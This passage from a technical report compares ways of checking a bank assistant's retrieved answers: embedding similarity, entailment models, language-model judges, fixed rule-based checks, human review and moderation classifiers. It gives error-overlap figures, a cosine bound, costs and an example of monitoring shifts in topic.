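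Their results also give a rough test of whether different models make the same errors. Jev was wrong on 100 of the 495 claims and GPT-6 Astra on 107. The number of disagreements implies that both were wrong on 66 claims. If their mistakes were independent, they would have shared only about 22. Some of the 66 may be claims that people labelled wrongly, or that are hard for anyone. Still, a second judge from another company provides much less independent evidence than one might hope. This comparison doesn't measure how often a judge overlooks errors made by the model it grades.

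Encoders trained on text pairs written by a language model, as Qwen3's are, may also inherit that model's blind spots. HCAT uses a language model to write its test questions, so any subject its questions leave out may go untested.

### What retrieval has already used up

An embedding score also shares errors with the search that comes before it. The search picks passages close to the question. The answer is normally about the question too, so it tends to be close to these passages whether or not they support it.

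A short calculation gives a lower limit. If the question has a cosine of x with a passage and y with the answer, the angle between passage and answer can't be larger than the sum of the other two angles. If that sum is at most 180°, then

cos(passage, answer) ≥ xy − √(1 − x²) √(1 − y²)

With x = y = 0.95, the limit is 0.9025 − 0.0975 = 0.805. An answer this close to the question would pass a threshold of 0.80 even if it stated the charge wrongly. With x = y = 0.80 the limit is only 0.28, so high scores aren't guaranteed in general. The real cosine will often be well above the limit, though, because question, passage and answer share a subject. (The calculation requires the same embedding of the question in both comparisons, which a system with separate instructions for search may not use.)

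The search has therefore already separated texts by subject, which is what similarity does best. Using a different encoder for the check would avoid some errors, but probably not the common insensitivity to prices and negation.

Calibration can't add a distinction that the embedding score doesn't make. A bank can also calibrate any checker, so calibration isn't an advantage of embeddings. Jev gives a probability that the bank can adjust. GPT-6 Astra gives only a verdict, but reviewers can measure how often each type of verdict is right. In Do Rosario and Atef's sample, about 89% of the claims GPT-6 Astra accepted were supported, and about 68% of those it rejected were unsupported. These percentages would change with the proportion of false claims in the bank's own traffic.

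### Fixed rule-based checks

Some questions about an answer need neither a cosine nor a judge. AuditKIT, the evaluation library by Arora and colleagues, has seven checks that run without any model:

| What the software checks | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The search found a complete set of passages for the answer, and the set is still in the final context (two checks) | A list of sufficient passages |
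| No document was out of date, and the user was allowed to see every document (two checks) | A dated copy of the collection, the date of the case and the user's identity |
| Cited passages exist and support the answer, its numbers are right, and the system declines exactly when it should (three checks) | Correct citations, a correct answer and a note of whether the question has one |

Suppose the bank writes a test question about withdrawals abroad and records "2%" as the correct figure. A number check should fail a2 because it doesn't contain that figure, even though a2 is very similar to c2. The check on the search can also reveal that the system never fetched an exception to the fee waiver, which can't be found by comparing the answer with the fetched passages. Customers' own questions come without a prepared answer, so only the checks on dates and access rights can run on them without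 extra work.

Rules fail when people write the same thing in ways the programmer didn't expect. Arora and colleagues tried a simpler number-matching rule on two language models' answers to 100 questions about an NVIDIA financial report. The rule compared only the first number in each text and treated "$26.97 billion" and "26,974 million" as different.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
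| Accepted by the number rule | 38% | 41% |
| Accepted by the language-model judge | 83% | 87% |
| BERTScore | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The rule and the judge disagreed on at least 45 of each model's 100 answers, so at least one of them was often wrong. Llama 3.1 scored higher on BERTScore, while Llama 2 scored slightly higher under both the rule and the judge, by margins that could be due to chance. The results show no sign that the judge favoured Llama 3.1, to which it was closely related. They come from a single company's report and a small judge model from 2024, so they are mainly a warning against relying on one measure.

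### The methods side by side

Claim-by-claim checking splits an answer into separate statements and checks each one with an entailment model, a language-model judge or a person. It therefore complements the other methods.

| Method | What it measures | Typical errors | Cost | Repeatability | What a reviewer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | Closeness in meaning, mostly in subject | Accepts wrong prices and missing conditions, rejects unusual wording | Very low, with reusable document embeddings | Same score for the same texts and encoder | The best match and the arithmetic |
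| Entailment model or small checker | Whether a passage supports a sentence | Long contexts and unfamiliar subjects | Low, with one run per pair | High if the version stays fixed | The passage and a probability |
| Claim-by-claim checking | Support for each statement | Poorly split claims, missed passages, omissions | One check or more per claim | Depends on the checker | Each claim with its verdict and evidence |
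| Language-model judge | Whatever the prompt describes | Depends on wording, may be too strict or too lenient | About $9 per 1,000 claims with GPT-6 Astra | May change with the run, prompt or version | The question, the verdict and any stated reason |
| Fixed rules | Dates, access rights, citations, numbers | Unexpected wording or units | Almost nothing to run, but preparing the answers takes work | Exact | The rule and the records it used |
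| Human review | Support, relevance and harm, as far as the instructions define them | Haste, missed details, disagreement | The highest | Varies between people | The reviewer's reasons, if recorded |

Splitting an answer into parts makes errors easier to locate, but it causes more false alarms as answers get longer, as the minimum groundedness score does. GauntletScore reduces this problem by counting evidence against a claim only when two of its models agree. It accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims than its frontier model did alone, but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones.

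A bank needs to take some care to get repeatable results from any model it rents. Do Rosario and Atef fixed the version of Jev for every request, because the vendor's default setting switches to new versions automatically. An encoder accessed through a vendor's interface may change in the same way. AuditKIT stores a code that identifies each run's model, data and settings, but Arora and colleagues caution that even two runs with the same code can differ.

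Human review sets the standard for the other methods, but it is slow and people also miss errors. At the pace that Irons and colleagues measured with full articles, checking 1,000 extracted facts would take almost 13 hours.

### Safety checks and moderation models

For safety, the main alternative to embeddings is a moderation model, usually a language model trained to recognise listed kinds of harmful content. Embeddings are more likely to work here than in faithfulness checks. An insult is in the answer itself, so encoding each text separately is only a small disadvantage.

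The results so far favour classifiers trained on embeddings over plain similarity scores. The classifiers that Verma, Maini and their colleagues trained performed well compared with dedicated safety models, though the conditions were not always equal. Kadadekar found that similarity to safe examples alone was little better than guessing. None of these tests used a bank's answers, so they don't show which method would work best on them.

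A moderation model works without any examples from the bank, but it uses its own definition of harm. A classifier trained on embeddings can learn the bank's definition, which might include recommending particular investments, if someone labels enough answers. The bank could reasonably use the moderation model to catch insults and dangerous instructions, and the classifier to catch violations of its own rules.

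### Where embedding scores are useful

Embeddings are a good choice when subject is what matters, or when another method makes the final decision.

*RAGScope* (2026) describes a score that takes milliseconds to compute and helps decide which answers go to a stronger judge. Embedding similarity could help select answers that stray from the subject in the same way. A low similarity score is a reason to check an answer first, but a high score shouldn't exempt it from checking, because an answer that needs checking can still score high, as a2 does at 0.84.

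A bank should compare any such screen with random selection. Do Rosario and Atef sent the claims Jev was least sure of to GPT-6 Astra, which gave a balanced accuracy of 74.1% for $2.92 per 1,000 claims. Sending a similar share at random did just as well, so the saving came from using the expensive model less often, and Jev's confidence added nothing measurable. An embedding screen that picks out 10% of answers is four times as good as chance if those answers contain 40% of the bad ones, but little better than chance if they contain 12%.

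Embeddings can select candidate evidence for an entailment model to check. If they first pick the ten passages closest to a sentence out of 1,000, the model needs ten runs for that sentence instead of 1,000. The paper *Deepchecks* (2026) describes a commercial tool that works this way. It extracts factual statements, finds the most relevant passages for each and computes an entailment score from them.

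The weakness of embeddings does less harm when they are used to retrieve passages for an entailment model, and it can even help. A search with a2 finds c2 because the difference in price has so little effect on the embeddings, and the entailment model can then detect the contradiction. Searching the whole collection, instead of only the context the assistant used, can also turn up an exception that the assistant missed. The checker may flag a faithful sentence if the search misses the supporting passage, or pass a misleading one if it misses the exception.

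**Tracking changes of topic.** The federal guidance lists changes in products, activities and clients among the reasons to monitor a model. A bank can sort each month's questions into the topics of its document map and compare each topic's share. Suppose questions about cash abroad rise from 5% in May to 20% in July. Word counts might miss part of the rise if some customers write "ATM in Spain" and others write "foreign withdrawal", but the embeddings of these phrases should be fairly close. The comparison requires the same encoder in both months but no human labels. Because customers now depend on a part of the collection that reviewers may hardly have tested, a person should check a fresh sample of answers about withdrawals, though the rise itself doesn't mean that the assistant's answers have got worse.
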